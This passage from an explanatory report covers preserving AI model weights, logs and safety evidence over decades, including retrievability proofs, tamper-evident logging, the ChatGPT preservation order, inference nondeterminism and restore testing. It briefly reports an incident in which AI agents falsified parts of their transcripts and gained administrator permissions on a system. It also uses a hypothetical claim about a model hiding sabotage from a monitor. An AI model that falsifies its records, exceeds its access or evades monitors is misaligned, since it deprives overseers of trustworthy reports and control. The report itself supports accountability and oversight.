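The auditor doesn't have to ask about every block. If 1% of the blocks are missing, a randomly chosen block has a 99% chance of being intact. The chance that 460 random blocks are all intact is

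0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098

so the check finds a gap with about 99% probability. This is true whether the file has a million blocks or a trillion. If the example file consists of 2 million blocks of one megabyte, the lab has to read only 460 megabytes, which takes seconds or at most a few minutes.

| Share of blocks missing | Chance that 460 random blocks reveal it | Random blocks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
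| 10% | Almost 100% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 37% | About 4,600 |
| One block in 2 million | 0.02% | 1.98 million |

Sampling often misses very small gaps, as the last row shows, and a small gap can ruin a weights file. To prevent this, the lab can use an erasure code to add about 1% of spare data, so that any 99% of the blocks restore the whole file. Losing less than 1% of the blocks then does no harm, and a check will very probably reveal a larger loss. The lab must not know in advance which blocks the auditor will request, so a public lottery draw or another unpredictable random number can determine the choice.

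A 2026 proposal would make such proofs routine. Each lab would register a model's fingerprint when archiving it, then regularly post a short proof, which anyone could check, that the lab still had the file. Labs could start voluntarily, and standards bodies or regulators could later adopt the procedure. A long public record is meant to build trust, including among future AI models that have to judge whether a lab keeps its promises.

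The proposal describes this as strictly safer than depositing the weights with an outsider, because it creates no new copies. Having fewer copies lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of loss. If a faulty script deleted the lab's only copies, the next proof would fail, and the public would learn that the model no longer existed. The proofs would be more useful if several custodians posted them, because if one lost its copy, the others could start replacing it within weeks.

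A valid proof also doesn't show how many copies exist or where they are. Five custodians could all answer from one shared cloud account. Secret sharing helps with the number of copies, because every share is different and a custodian can't use one to answer for another. All five shares could still be in the same building, so somebody has to inspect the custodians too.

### False entries, missing entries and the wrong file

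A fingerprint protects a false record as well as a true one. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified parts of some transcripts during their runs. Even if OpenAI had sent a hash of each line to five witnesses within a second, the witnesses would have certified the false lines.

Omissions are even harder to detect. If a company numbers its log entries, outsiders can notice when number 5,001 follows number 4,999. But an event that never reaches the logging software doesn't get a number. A company might leave some agents out of its logging system by mistake, or deliberately run an embarrassing test on a machine that isn't logged.

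Outsiders can check a public service's logs for omissions by sending test requests from ordinary accounts. They save the requests and answers, then ask the company to prove that each is in the log. If the company randomly leaves out 1% of requests, 460 test requests have a 99% chance of revealing it. The method fails if the company leaves out only conversations where the model did something dangerous, since the test requests probably won't include any. It also doesn't work for agents that only employees can use.

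A proof of retrievability has a similar weakness, because a lab could register a file of zeros and preserve it for 30 years. The 2026 proposal therefore calls for an outside auditor to confirm that the registered file is a real model. The auditor could load the file, send it a set of prompts and compare its answers with those of the public service. The answers may not match exactly, since the same model can respond slightly differently on different chips. The auditor also needs the rest of the inference bundle, because a different system prompt can change the answers completely. This comparison is possible only while the service is running, so the lab should register the file at release instead of waiting until it retires the model.

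An independent party who is present during recording can check things that no later auditor can. During an evaluation, an observer could see which model the staff loaded, how many runs they started and whether they discarded any. For continuous logs, the machines could send each entry to the company and a second organisation at the same time. The second organisation could then compare the entries with records the logging software didn't produce, such as network traffic or the number of hours each chip was busy. For example, if the chips were busy for 10,000 hours but the logged runs account for only 8,000, the company would have to explain the difference.

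The observer could sign the hashes, note any gaps and leave the contents with the custodians. It can still miss activity on machines it doesn't know about, and it may hesitate to report a problem if the company funds its work.

### What an outside investigator needed

Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI on July 29, 2026, more than two weeks after the part of the incident they were investigating had ended. They relied mainly on a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, the investigators could reconstruct which agents had influenced others. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data.

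Having two records of the same events let them test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of those agents' transcripts had gaps, so the data contained a little over 90% of the activity. If OpenAI had kept only the transcripts, nobody could have made these estimates.

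How the company selected the records also affected the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added 1,196, some of them duplicates, found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators say the additional data substantially deepened their understanding. An archive should therefore keep whole sets of runs and record how anyone sampled them, because an investigator may have different questions from the person who chose the sample.

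The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts didn't record the times. They tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A time stamp for each action in the log would have saved them this work.

The investigators also had to consider whether anyone had altered the records. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out. If outside witnesses had held hourly tree heads from the preceding days, the investigators could have used a few hashes to check whether the older messages were intact. OpenAI also stated that the transcripts were unredacted, which the investigators could have checked with fingerprints from early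 July.

Shortly before this investigation began, METR had called for companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

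A complete log of a public chatbot contains medical questions, family quarrels and business plans. OpenAI normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. This policy conflicted with *The New York Times*'s wish to search the logs for evidence in its copyright case against the company.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to set aside output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order covered conversations users had asked OpenAI to delete, and even those that privacy law gave them a right to erase. Days later, the judge refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

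OpenAI appealed the order. Its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and says it conflicts with the company's privacy promises. The order affected free users and most individual subscribers, but not users of ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also excluded business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their conversations. Even this very broad order therefore could not produce a complete record of what the models had done.

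On October 9, the judge approved an agreement between the two sides to end the general duty. OpenAI no longer had to keep deleted conversations from September 26 onward. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it still had to keep the older data, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to preserve future outputs from certain accounts. OpenAI said it stored the remaining data from April to September 2025 separately, and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

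Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts tend to order broad preservation first and narrow it once the parties supply facts about cost and privacy. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one region, product or group of users. A lab with these controls could preserve the logs of an incident without keeping everyone else's conversations.

MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Judge Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing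 protected text. An archive that keeps conversations for decades has to expect similar demands, whatever it promised users.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching them. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for eight of the newspapers, who accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". These are one side's allegations. With witnessed tree heads, both sides could at least have agreed on how many log entries existed on a given date and which of them OpenAI could no longer produce.

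### Deleting contents but keeping proof

If a company deletes an entry from a Merkle tree but keeps its hash, outsiders can still verify all the other entries, as Gondrom and colleagues point out. The company should also delete the random number it added to the entry before hashing, so that nobody can test guesses about the contents. A new log entry can record who approved the deletion, when and why. Outsiders can then see whether deletions follow the published schedule or suddenly increase after an incident.

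Deleting an entry is harder when several custodians hold copies, some of them offline. The company could encrypt each conversation with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which would make every copy unreadable at once. This protects users only as long as the cipher remains unbroken, so custodians should still erase the files when they next handle the tapes.

It is usually better to keep personal conversations only for a short period, unless they are connected to an incident. Removing names does not make the conversations safe to store permanently, because details of people's jobs, illnesses and families can still reveal who they are. Researchers could keep statistics about the deleted conversations, but nobody could later search the text for a harm recognised only after deletion.

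Trade secrets are easier to handle because most lose their value within years. A custodian could keep them sealed until an agreed date. Until then, the company can publish a redacted safety report and still prove that the visible parts are original. The company hashes each paragraph, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and registers the root before release. In the public version, it replaces each secret paragraph with its hash. Readers can recompute the root and compare it with the registered one, so the company can't later replace a hidden paragraph with a more flattering one.

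Hazardous outputs may never become safe to publish. If a model gave testers working instructions for a biological weapon, the transcript is the best evidence of what the model could do, but a thief could follow the instructions without the weights. The score, the method and a signed statement by independent reviewers would be enough for most later readers. A custodian could keep the full transcript under secret sharing for a fixed period, in case someone disputes the reviewers' judgement, and then destroy it. After that, the hash would still show that the transcript had existed, but nobody could check whether the reviewers had been right.

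## Will old weights still run and old safety cases still make sense?

Custodians will probably still be able to run a 2026 model in 2056 if they keep the whole inference bundle and regularly practise using it. Old safety cases are more likely to stop making sense, because readers also need evidence and reasons that the writers may never have recorded. Fixity checks test only the stored bits, so they don't show whether a model still runs or a safety case can still be understood.

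### What to save beside the weights

| Item | Purpose | Result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Specifies how the weights combine | The weights are just a long list of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered fragments and back | The model receives the wrong numbers and writes nonsense |
| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's turn starts and ends | The model may continue the user's question instead of answering it |
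| Numerical format | Specifies how the bits encode each weight | Software misreads every weight |
| Inference code | Carries out the calculation and picks each word | Engineers have to write it again |
| Compiler and driver versions | Translate the code for a particular chip | The code may not start, or may round differently |
| System prompt | Gives the company's standing instructions | The model's tone, rules and refusals change |
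| Tools | Let the model search, run code or use other programs | An agent can't repeat its earlier work |
| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers | The model seems more willing to help with dangerous requests than the public service was |

Some of these gaps are immediately obvious. For example, BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but a program that mistakes BF16 for FP16 reads 1 as 1.875 and 0.5 as 1.75. The model then produces gibberish, and an engineer starts looking for the cause. Gaps that cause no error are worse, because the model still writes fluently with the wrong system prompt or a slightly wrong chat template, and a historian may believe that users in 2026 saw the same answers.

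*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions that identical weights, from models anyone can download, have already performed differently at different hosting companies, which fits differences in their templates, rounding and serving software. Those companies had current documentation and could ask the developers for help, but that help may no longer be available in 2056.

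Tonkin and Tourte, in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, describe the same obstacles in AI research generally. Researchers often can't repeat earlier work because its documentation is incomplete or it relied on particular versions of software and services. Even the choice of cloud platform can change the results significantly. They also warn that a dataset's intended purpose is hard to work out afterwards. A lab should therefore assemble the bundle when it releases the model, while the engineers who built it are still there.

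The open-source tool darsay (version 0.20.1, October 2026) stores public models as bundles with fixed versions, checksums, licences and a record of where each file came from. It can then run supported models without an internet connection, and its documentation explains how to recover an archive without the tool itself. But it prepares the software environment only when someone first runs the model. An archivist should prepare the environment before storing the bundle, and keep copies of all the software instead of a list of downloads, because the download sites may disappear.

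### Keeping the hardware, emulating it or porting the model

The most direct way to keep a model running is to keep its machines. The example model needs 25 chips. If 5% fail each year, which is a guess, about 21% still work after 30 years (0.95³⁰). The custodian would have to start with about 117 chips to have 25 left on average after 30 years, or 42 to have 25 left after ten. At a guessed $25,000 each, the 117 chips would cost $2.9 million, not counting spare cables, power supplies and cooling equipment.

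An emulator is a program that imitates an old machine on a new one. Archivists have long used emulators for old games and office software, but a language model needs far more computing power than those do. If the example model uses all its weights for every token, it performs about two trillion calculations per token. An emulator that managed a billion calculations per second would need 2,000 seconds for one token and 12 days for an answer of 500 tokens. A thousand such emulators could in principle finish in 17 minutes. That is too slow for a conversation, but a court could wait that long for the answer to an important question. The greater difficulty is that an emulator has to copy exactly how the original chips round numbers, and chip makers don't publish every detail of this.

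Porting means rewriting the inference code for whatever machines are then in use. Most of the code companies use is there to make the model fast. A plain version that only has to give the right answer can be as short as a few hundred or a few thousand lines. If the archive keeps such a version and a written description of the mathematics, engineers in 2056 can translate it even if nobody still uses today's programming languages.

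| Strategy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hardware | Closest to the original behaviour | Chips and spare parts run out | The first ten years |
| Emulate it | Runs the original code unchanged | Very slow, and needs undocumented details of the chip | Disputes over exact behaviour |
| Port the model | Fast on new machines, and cheap | Each port can introduce small errors | Decades of storage |

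Porting is the best main strategy for keeping old weights runnable for decades. Companies already port any model that stays in service, as Claude Opus 3 has, but may not port one in cold storage. Errors can also add up if engineers compare each port only with the one before it, so they should compare every port with outputs from the original system.

### Why the same weights give different answers

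That comparison is hard because even the original system doesn't always give the same answer twice. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. BF16, the number format many models use for calculations, keeps fewer than three significant digits.

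A chip speeds up a long sum by splitting it into parts. The split can depend on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed the results. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. A different chip or software version can also change the results.

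The lab then sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and reports that the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the software ran more slowly.

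In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much the hardware matters by running four small models on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely next token, so in theory each model should have given the same answers on every set-up. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. It therefore chose a different word, which could change everything it wrote afterwards.

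When one model answered 500 mathematics problems in BF16 across 12 set-ups, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point. Its accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On a 30-problem test, the standard deviation was about nine points, or nearly three problems. An archive can therefore expect to reproduce the score on a large test much more reliably than a particular transcript.

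With 32-bit calculations, only 2.2% of answers to the 500 problems diverged. 32-bit calculation doubles the memory and time needed, but Yuan and colleagues also built a version that uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit one by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them one layer at a time. Fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. Speed matters little to an archive, so its plain version of the code should calculate in 32 bits and handle one request at a time. The models in the study had only seven or eight billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a frontier model would be as stable.

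These differences also affect investigations. Suppose a transcript from 2026 shows a model doing something dangerous, and an investigator in 2056 runs the same prompt and gets a harmless answer. The transcript could still be accurate, because the original system might also have given a harmless answer in most runs. If the model behaves dangerously in only 1% of runs, the investigator may need several hundred attempts to see it once.

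### A restore test with a stated tolerance

A restore test shows whether a rebuilt system is close enough to the original. No standard test for archived language models exists, but the measurements above suggest how one could work:

1. Before retiring the model, the lab chooses 1,000 prompts. They include long documents, several languages, requests the model should refuse and tasks that use tools.
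2. The lab runs the archived files and saves each prompt, the answer, and the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position.
3. It repeats the runs on different chips and batch sizes to measure how much the probabilities normally vary.
4. Years later, the custodian gives the rebuilt system each stored prompt together with the stored answer, and records the probabilities it assigns at every position.
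5. The custodian compares the two sets of probabilities.

Supplying the stored answer keeps the two systems on the same text. If the rebuilt system wrote its own answer, one changed word near the beginning would make the rest impossible to compare. With 500 tokens per answer and eight bytes per probability, the saved results take up

1,000 × 500 × 20 × 8 bytes = 80 megabytes

which is tiny beside 2 TB of weights.

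The lab should record the model's answers from the archived files, not from its public service. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may silently replace a model while keeping its name, so answers saved from the service might come from a different version.

The tolerance should come from the third step. If the probabilities differ by 0.5 percentage points on average between the lab's own machines, the custodian could accept an average difference of up to one point. The limit for any single position should be wider. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of "know" changed by 3.1 points between two healthy set-ups, so a one-point limit at every position would reject a good copy. The copy should also have to pass on each type of prompt separately, because a fault that affects only one language might not show up in the overall average.

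The lab should then confirm that the test can fail. It can run the test with the wrong chat template, with a missing system prompt and with weights rounded to fewer bits, and tighten the limits if any of these versions pass. The last case is realistic, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared outputs to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. The test can't replace fixity checks, though, since it could miss a few damaged weights.

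The websites an agent visited in 2026 won't exist in the same form in 2056, so the lab has to save each tool's responses and play them back when it tests the restored model. If the model makes a request that the agent didn't make in 2026, there will be no saved response and the test can't continue from there.

A yearly test would be reasonable, with an extra one after every port and whenever a new custodian receives the bundle. If the custodian tests only every ten years, a fault goes unnoticed for five years on average, and by then the people who could have explained it may have left. Renting 25 chips for a day at $3 an hour each costs $1,800. The engineers' time would cost more, especially in years when something has stopped working.

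Yearly tests are riskier if several custodians hold the weights as shares, because somebody has to rebuild the full model each time. They can avoid most of this risk by testing a small model with the same architecture and random weights, which contains no secrets. Running it shows whether the code, drivers and number formats still work. The custodians could then rebuild the real model only every five or ten years.

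### Following one claim back to its evidence

Safety cases don't need special hardware, but they depend on other records. A safety case might claim, "In tests, the model hid sabotage from our monitor in 3% of attempts, below our limit of 5%." To check this in 2056, a reader would have to trace it through several other records.

If a safety case reports a 3% success rate without the number of attempts, the reader can't tell how strong the evidence is. If the model succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the company couldn't be confident that it was under its own limit. If the model succeeded in 300 of 10,000, the range is about 2.7% to 3.4%, and the company's claim is much stronger.

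The second depends on the transcripts and on the person or program that decided which attempts counted as hidden sabotage. Companies often use another AI model to make that decision. If a company has lost that model but kept the transcripts, people or a newer model can grade them again, provided the transcripts are authentic. If it kept only the grades, nobody can check whether the grader missed much of the sabotage.

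The reader also needs the tasks, because a low success rate means little if they gave the model no realistic chance to hide anything. The task dataset may have belonged to a contractor that has since gone out of business. The reader needs the exact version used in the test, since testers sometimes correct or remove tasks after seeing the results.

The company may have calculated the 5% limit from an estimate of how much damage one undetected act could cause, or a committee may have picked it because earlier models scored 4%. If the reasons were in a chat channel that the company deleted, a reader can't tell which happened. They can confirm that the model met the limit, but not that meeting it made the model safe.

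The claim also assumes that the company used the same monitor after release and that the monitor covered most of the model's work. Only monitoring data from that period can confirm this, and a company might delete such data after six months. A later reader may then have thorough evidence about the monitor but be unable to tell whether the company rarely used it.

The last part of a safety case is the expert judgement that the tests were similar enough to real work for the results to matter. A signature doesn't preserve the reasoning behind that judgement, so the archive should record what the experts saw, how much time they had, which objections they raised and who disagreed.

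The company can test these links, as it tests the model, by giving outsiders a random selection of claims every few years and asking them to find the original evidence without the authors' help. If 10% of the claims have a broken link, a sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one. Early tests matter most, because a missing file may still be on somebody's laptop a year later.

### What the nuclear industry has learned about old records

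Nuclear operators have had this problem for longer. Governments plan to bury long-lived waste in repositories that take decades to build and fill, and the most dangerous waste remains hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. From 2011 to 2018, the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, studied how to keep information about these sites. Its *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) gives the results.

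A Hungarian case closely resembles the invented claim above. The operator of a radioactive waste facility needed a new safety assessment to extend its licence. It still had the earlier data, but nobody could establish which measurements had gone into the previous assessment or how they had been processed. The operator had to repeat some of the sampling and measurements. An AI company could repeat its measurements only if it still had a working copy of the model.

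Reconstructing lost information can be slow and hazardous. In a survey about dismantling nuclear facilities, one project spent more than a quarter of its total time recovering a minimum of critical information. Workers also had to measure contamination again, which exposed them to more radiation. The survey received only 11 answers, so it shows that such losses happen but not how often.

The agency also commissioned a study of 21 landfills and contaminated sites outside the nuclear industry, in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. Decaying materials and technical failures were the least important causes of lost records. Most losses came from poor record-keeping, lack of money, staff changes and, in some cases, deliberate destruction. This suggests that the people running an AI archive should worry at least as much about staff and budget as about file formats. But many of those records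 were on paper, which needs far less maintenance than software.

Nuclear waste law covers only part of the problem. A 2011 European directive requires countries to plan how they will preserve knowledge of a waste repository after it closes. France requires a detailed file on each site, and national archives keep the records they accept indefinitely. But the Nuclear Energy Agency compared the rules of 12 countries and found none that required anyone to preserve the ability to understand the records. The agency also notes that a private waste company may have no legal duty to give its records to a public archive.

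The agency says that putting records in an archive is not enough by itself, and that no single method will preserve them for centuries. It recommends keeping sets of records in several archives at local or regional, national and international levels. This is the judgement of experienced specialists, not a measured result, but it agrees with the calculations and failures described earlier.

Several archives help only if each holds a usable set of records. Records about nuclear waste are often scattered among waste producers, research institutes, regulators and commercial storage companies, so no one place holds them all. A frontier model's evaluation history can be scattered in the same way.

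Readers can't find what they need in an archive that keeps everything. The Nuclear Energy Agency therefore proposes two smaller collections for each nuclear waste repository. One is a summary of about 40 pages for people without specialist knowledge, which many libraries, schools and town halls would keep. The other is a set of original documents that later generations would need to understand the site and make informed decisions about it. There would be at least two copies of these essential records, one in the national archives. An AI company could write a similar summary for each model and choose the essential records behind its safety case, while keeping the full transcripts for investigators.

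People also have to keep practising the skills that the records describe. The agency gives the example of the Ise shrine in Japan, which builders take down and rebuild every few decades so that each generation learns how to build it. Regular ports and restore tests would give people the same kind of practice with an old model. Some skills may not need constant use. Knowledge specialists told the agency that an organisation can preserve the essentials of a subject, perhaps for a hundred years, by writing them down and training people occasionally.

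The nuclear comparison has limits. In every country the agency studied, a repository must remain safe even if all its records are lost. A safety case for an AI model has no such fallback, because its conclusions can't be checked without the evidence. The agency also admits that nobody can judge today whether its methods will work for a thousand years. The work continues in an expert group that, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2025), is developing new ways to pass on knowledge about high-level waste.

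### Could later AI systems rebuild what is missing?

AI systems in 2056 will probably be able to reconstruct any software they need, so losing the original software may not matter much. AI systems already write and translate programs well, and they would get immediate feedback when rebuilding inference code. A badly wrong guess about the architecture produces nonsense, while a nearly correct one produces readable text. If 20 details of the design each had two possible versions, there would be about a million combinations (2²⁰), and a program could try them all.

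But readable text doesn't prove that the program is exactly right. Several slightly different versions may all write fluently yet behave differently on the rare requests that matter most to an investigator. The 80 megabytes of saved probabilities would let a future AI system measure how closely its version matched the original. The optimistic argument therefore justifies spending less on preserving old compilers, but not skipping the recordings.

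| Lost item | Could a later AI system recover it? |
|---|---|
| Inference code | Probably, especially if test outputs survive |
| Architecture | Probably, from the sizes and names of the parts of the weights file |
| Tokenizer | Perhaps for common fragments, with rare ones remaining uncertain |
| System prompt | Only if surviving transcripts or other documents reveal it |
| Weights of the model or a safety filter | No |
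| Deleted transcripts and monitoring data | No, unless another record contains them |
| Unrecorded reasons for a safety limit | No |
| Encryption key | Only if somebody breaks the cipher |

A later AI system can recover only what the surviving material determines. If two different events in 2026 would have left the same files, even a more intelligent system couldn't tell from them which one happened. A hash can confirm that a recovered transcript is the right one, but it doesn't contain enough information to recreate a long transcript.

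Retraining the model wouldn't bring back lost weights. Tonkin and Tourte note that training involves several sources of randomness, so different runs of the same task usually give different results. A retrained model might get similar scores but lack the flaw that an investigator wanted to study. Much of the original training data may also have disappeared, or people may have withdrawn consent for its use.

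Later AI systems could also make the historical record less reliable by filling its gaps with convincing fabrications. A system that had read thousands of genuine transcripts could write a plausible version of a missing one, or a sensible explanation for a limit that a committee had picked at random. Custodians should label any such reconstruction clearly and store it separately from the originals, because readers may have no way to tell them apart once they are mixed.

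## How does a lab's archive differ from a public one, and who else could hold copies?

A lab's archive serves the company that owns it, which can restrict access, delete material or close the archive. A public archive serves outside readers but can keep only what it obtains, which so far has rarely included the weights of closed models.

### The two kinds of archive compared

Most of the entries for labs come from Anthropic's promise, the most detailed one that any lab has published.

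| | A lab's own archive | A public archive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the option of reusing and studying old models | Give later readers access |
| Owner | The company | A library, foundation or government |
| Who may read | Anyone the company admits | Everyone, or nobody until a stated condition is met |
| Who may delete | The company's managers | Staff who follow a policy, sometimes at a publisher's request |
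| Who checks | Employees | Staff, partner libraries and sometimes outside auditors |
| Funding | The company's revenue | Donations, fees or taxes |
| Succession plan | Anthropic intends to look for one | ISO 16363 requires one |
| Would users notice a loss? | Not if the model is in cold storage | Soon for popular items, perhaps never for others |

Anthropic says it keeps model weights so that it isn't "irreversibly closing any doors", which covers the models it might want again. A historian might also want an unreleased model that failed its safety tests, but Anthropic's promise to keep weights usually wouldn't cover one.

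A lab that owns an archive can decide whether its critics get access. One concern in an essay on vale.rocks is that a company could turn away a journalist preparing an exposé. Companies also benefit, according to the essay, when embarrassing models disappear, such as those that repeat copyrighted text or explain how to build a pipe bomb, because nobody can then test the models to check claims about them.

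A public archive may be independent, but site owners can still limit what it collects and shows. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block the crawler that the Wayback Machine commonly uses. *The Guardian* lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. Willison noted in August 2025 that Reddit now lets the archive record only its home page.

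Outsiders can check some of what a lab does. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a framework that covers protecting weights and that the company uses to comply with California's SB 53, which the state can enforce. No such law backs the company's promise to preserve weights.

Labs have far more money than public archives. According to Filmmaker Magazine, the Internet Archive has about 200 staff and a yearly budget of around $30 million. That whole budget would keep about 45 models like the example ready to use, at the earlier estimate of $657,000 a year each. A public archive could therefore afford to store many models but not to run them for everyone.

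Organizations don't always notice when material disappears from their archives. Heise online's *Humanity's Memory* reports that Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, told of editors who found material missing from their own archives and could find it only in his. A lab could similarly lose an old model and not notice until somebody asks for it years later.

Occasionally a lab's private copies become a historical collection. *Collective Memory Through Computer Memories* (Volynskaya, 2024) examines SAILDART, a digital archive that came from the backup tapes of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Historians can't count on this happening again, because a company that overwrites its backups on a schedule keeps no old copies.

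### The Gen AI Archive in St. Gallen

In 2026, the new foundation Internet Archive Switzerland and the University of St. Gallen's School of Computer Science announced a Gen AI Archive led by Damian Borth, a professor at the university. According to the Internet Archive's launch notice, the partners "aim to begin archiving AI models". The notice doesn't specify which models or list any holdings. heise online reports that the partners want to preserve both the models and their outputs.

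The launch notice also mentions no agreement with an AI company, and the foundation can't collect closed weights the way its American sister organization collects web pages. Rodriguez and Thierstein explain in *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future* that a web crawler saves static pages but not a service that depends on a company's server. They conclude that archivists need the developers' cooperation, and suggest that researchers look at open alternatives to models like ChatGPT.

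A lab might hesitate to cooperate because of the foundation's views on secrecy. Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* (2026) quotes the description of the foundation's other main project: "We reject the concept of 'dark archives', because history should not be hidden." That project rescues threatened cultural records, and the foundation may adopt a different rule for AI models. But a lab would almost certainly insist on a dark archive for closed weights.

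Open models are a more realistic start. A hundred models the size of the 2 TB example would take up 200 TB, or ten large hard drives per replica. While the download pages still exist, the archive could also collect safety reports, system cards and instructions for running each model.

### Why popular open models can still disappear

Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them without any preservation plan. These copies are in many countries and under separate control, so no single company or court can easily destroy them all.

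Some withdrawn models have survived because users kept copies. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already saved it put it back online. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but other people soon uploaded their own copies.

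Both rescues happened while the models were new or in heavy use. People delete old models to make room for better ones. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, half of the remaining copies disappear each year, and nobody makes new ones. After ten years about 98 copies are left, and after 17 years the expected number falls below one. With a thousandth as many downloads, it falls below one after seven years, only ten years sooner.

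The exact version of a model is more likely to be lost than its name. A developer can correct the files without changing the name, and later users then download the corrected files. Many people keep only a version with the weights rounded to fewer bits, because the original doesn't fit on their machines, and others keep a version they have retrained for a special purpose. In 2056 a historian might find several files with the right name and be unable to tell which one was tested in a 2026 paper.

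Many apparent copies also depend on one platform. If a thousand programs download a model from Hugging Face each time they start, deleting the model's page affects them all. File-sharing networks avoid this, but a file becomes unavailable there when the last person with a complete copy disconnects.

A published hash would make accidental copies much more useful, because an archivist could use it to confirm that a file from a stranger's old drive matched the original. An archive should still keep several replicas of its own, especially of unpopular versions. Large open models are also worth preserving, according to antirez, because they contain a compressed, imperfect record of web pages that are disappearing.

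### Who could hold closed material?

Nobody has tested any of the following custodians with frontier weights, so the ratings are judgements based on what each kind of institution does now.

| Custodian | Independence from the lab | Security for weights | Likely lifespan | Power to refuse deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National archive | High | Good where it already stores classified files | Centuries | Strong if a statute protects the deposit |
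| Legal-deposit library | High | Usually too weak | Centuries | Strong for published works |
| Government AI institute | Medium, since it needs the lab's cooperation | Potentially good | Uncertain | Depends on the government |
| Commercial escrow agent | Medium, since the lab may pay it | Good for ordinary software | Perhaps decades | Only what the contract gives |
| University | Medium, or low if the lab funds it | Usually too weak | Centuries | Only what the contract gives |
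| Consortium of rival labs | High from one lab, low from the industry | Very good | As long as the industry supports it | Only what the contract gives |

National archives have the best record of keeping closed files for decades. Their main duty is to government records, so a lab would probably have to deposit its files by agreement. The deposit would give little protection against the lab if the agreement let the lab order the files destroyed. Richard Nixon made an agreement of this kind in 1974 with the official then responsible for the US National Archives. It would have let Nixon order the destruction of the White House tapes after five years, but Congress overrode it with a statute, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1977.

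Legal-deposit libraries receive copies of works that publishers are required by law to deliver. These laws generally don't cover closed weights, which are unpublished, but they may cover published safety reports. British rules let a publisher ask the libraries to withhold a digital work from readers for up to three years at a time if access would harm the publisher's interests. National libraries are also paying attention to AI models, and *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and colleagues, September 2026) reports early results of a survey on the subject. However, defending secret model files against a foreign intelligence service requires much more than knowing how to handle them.

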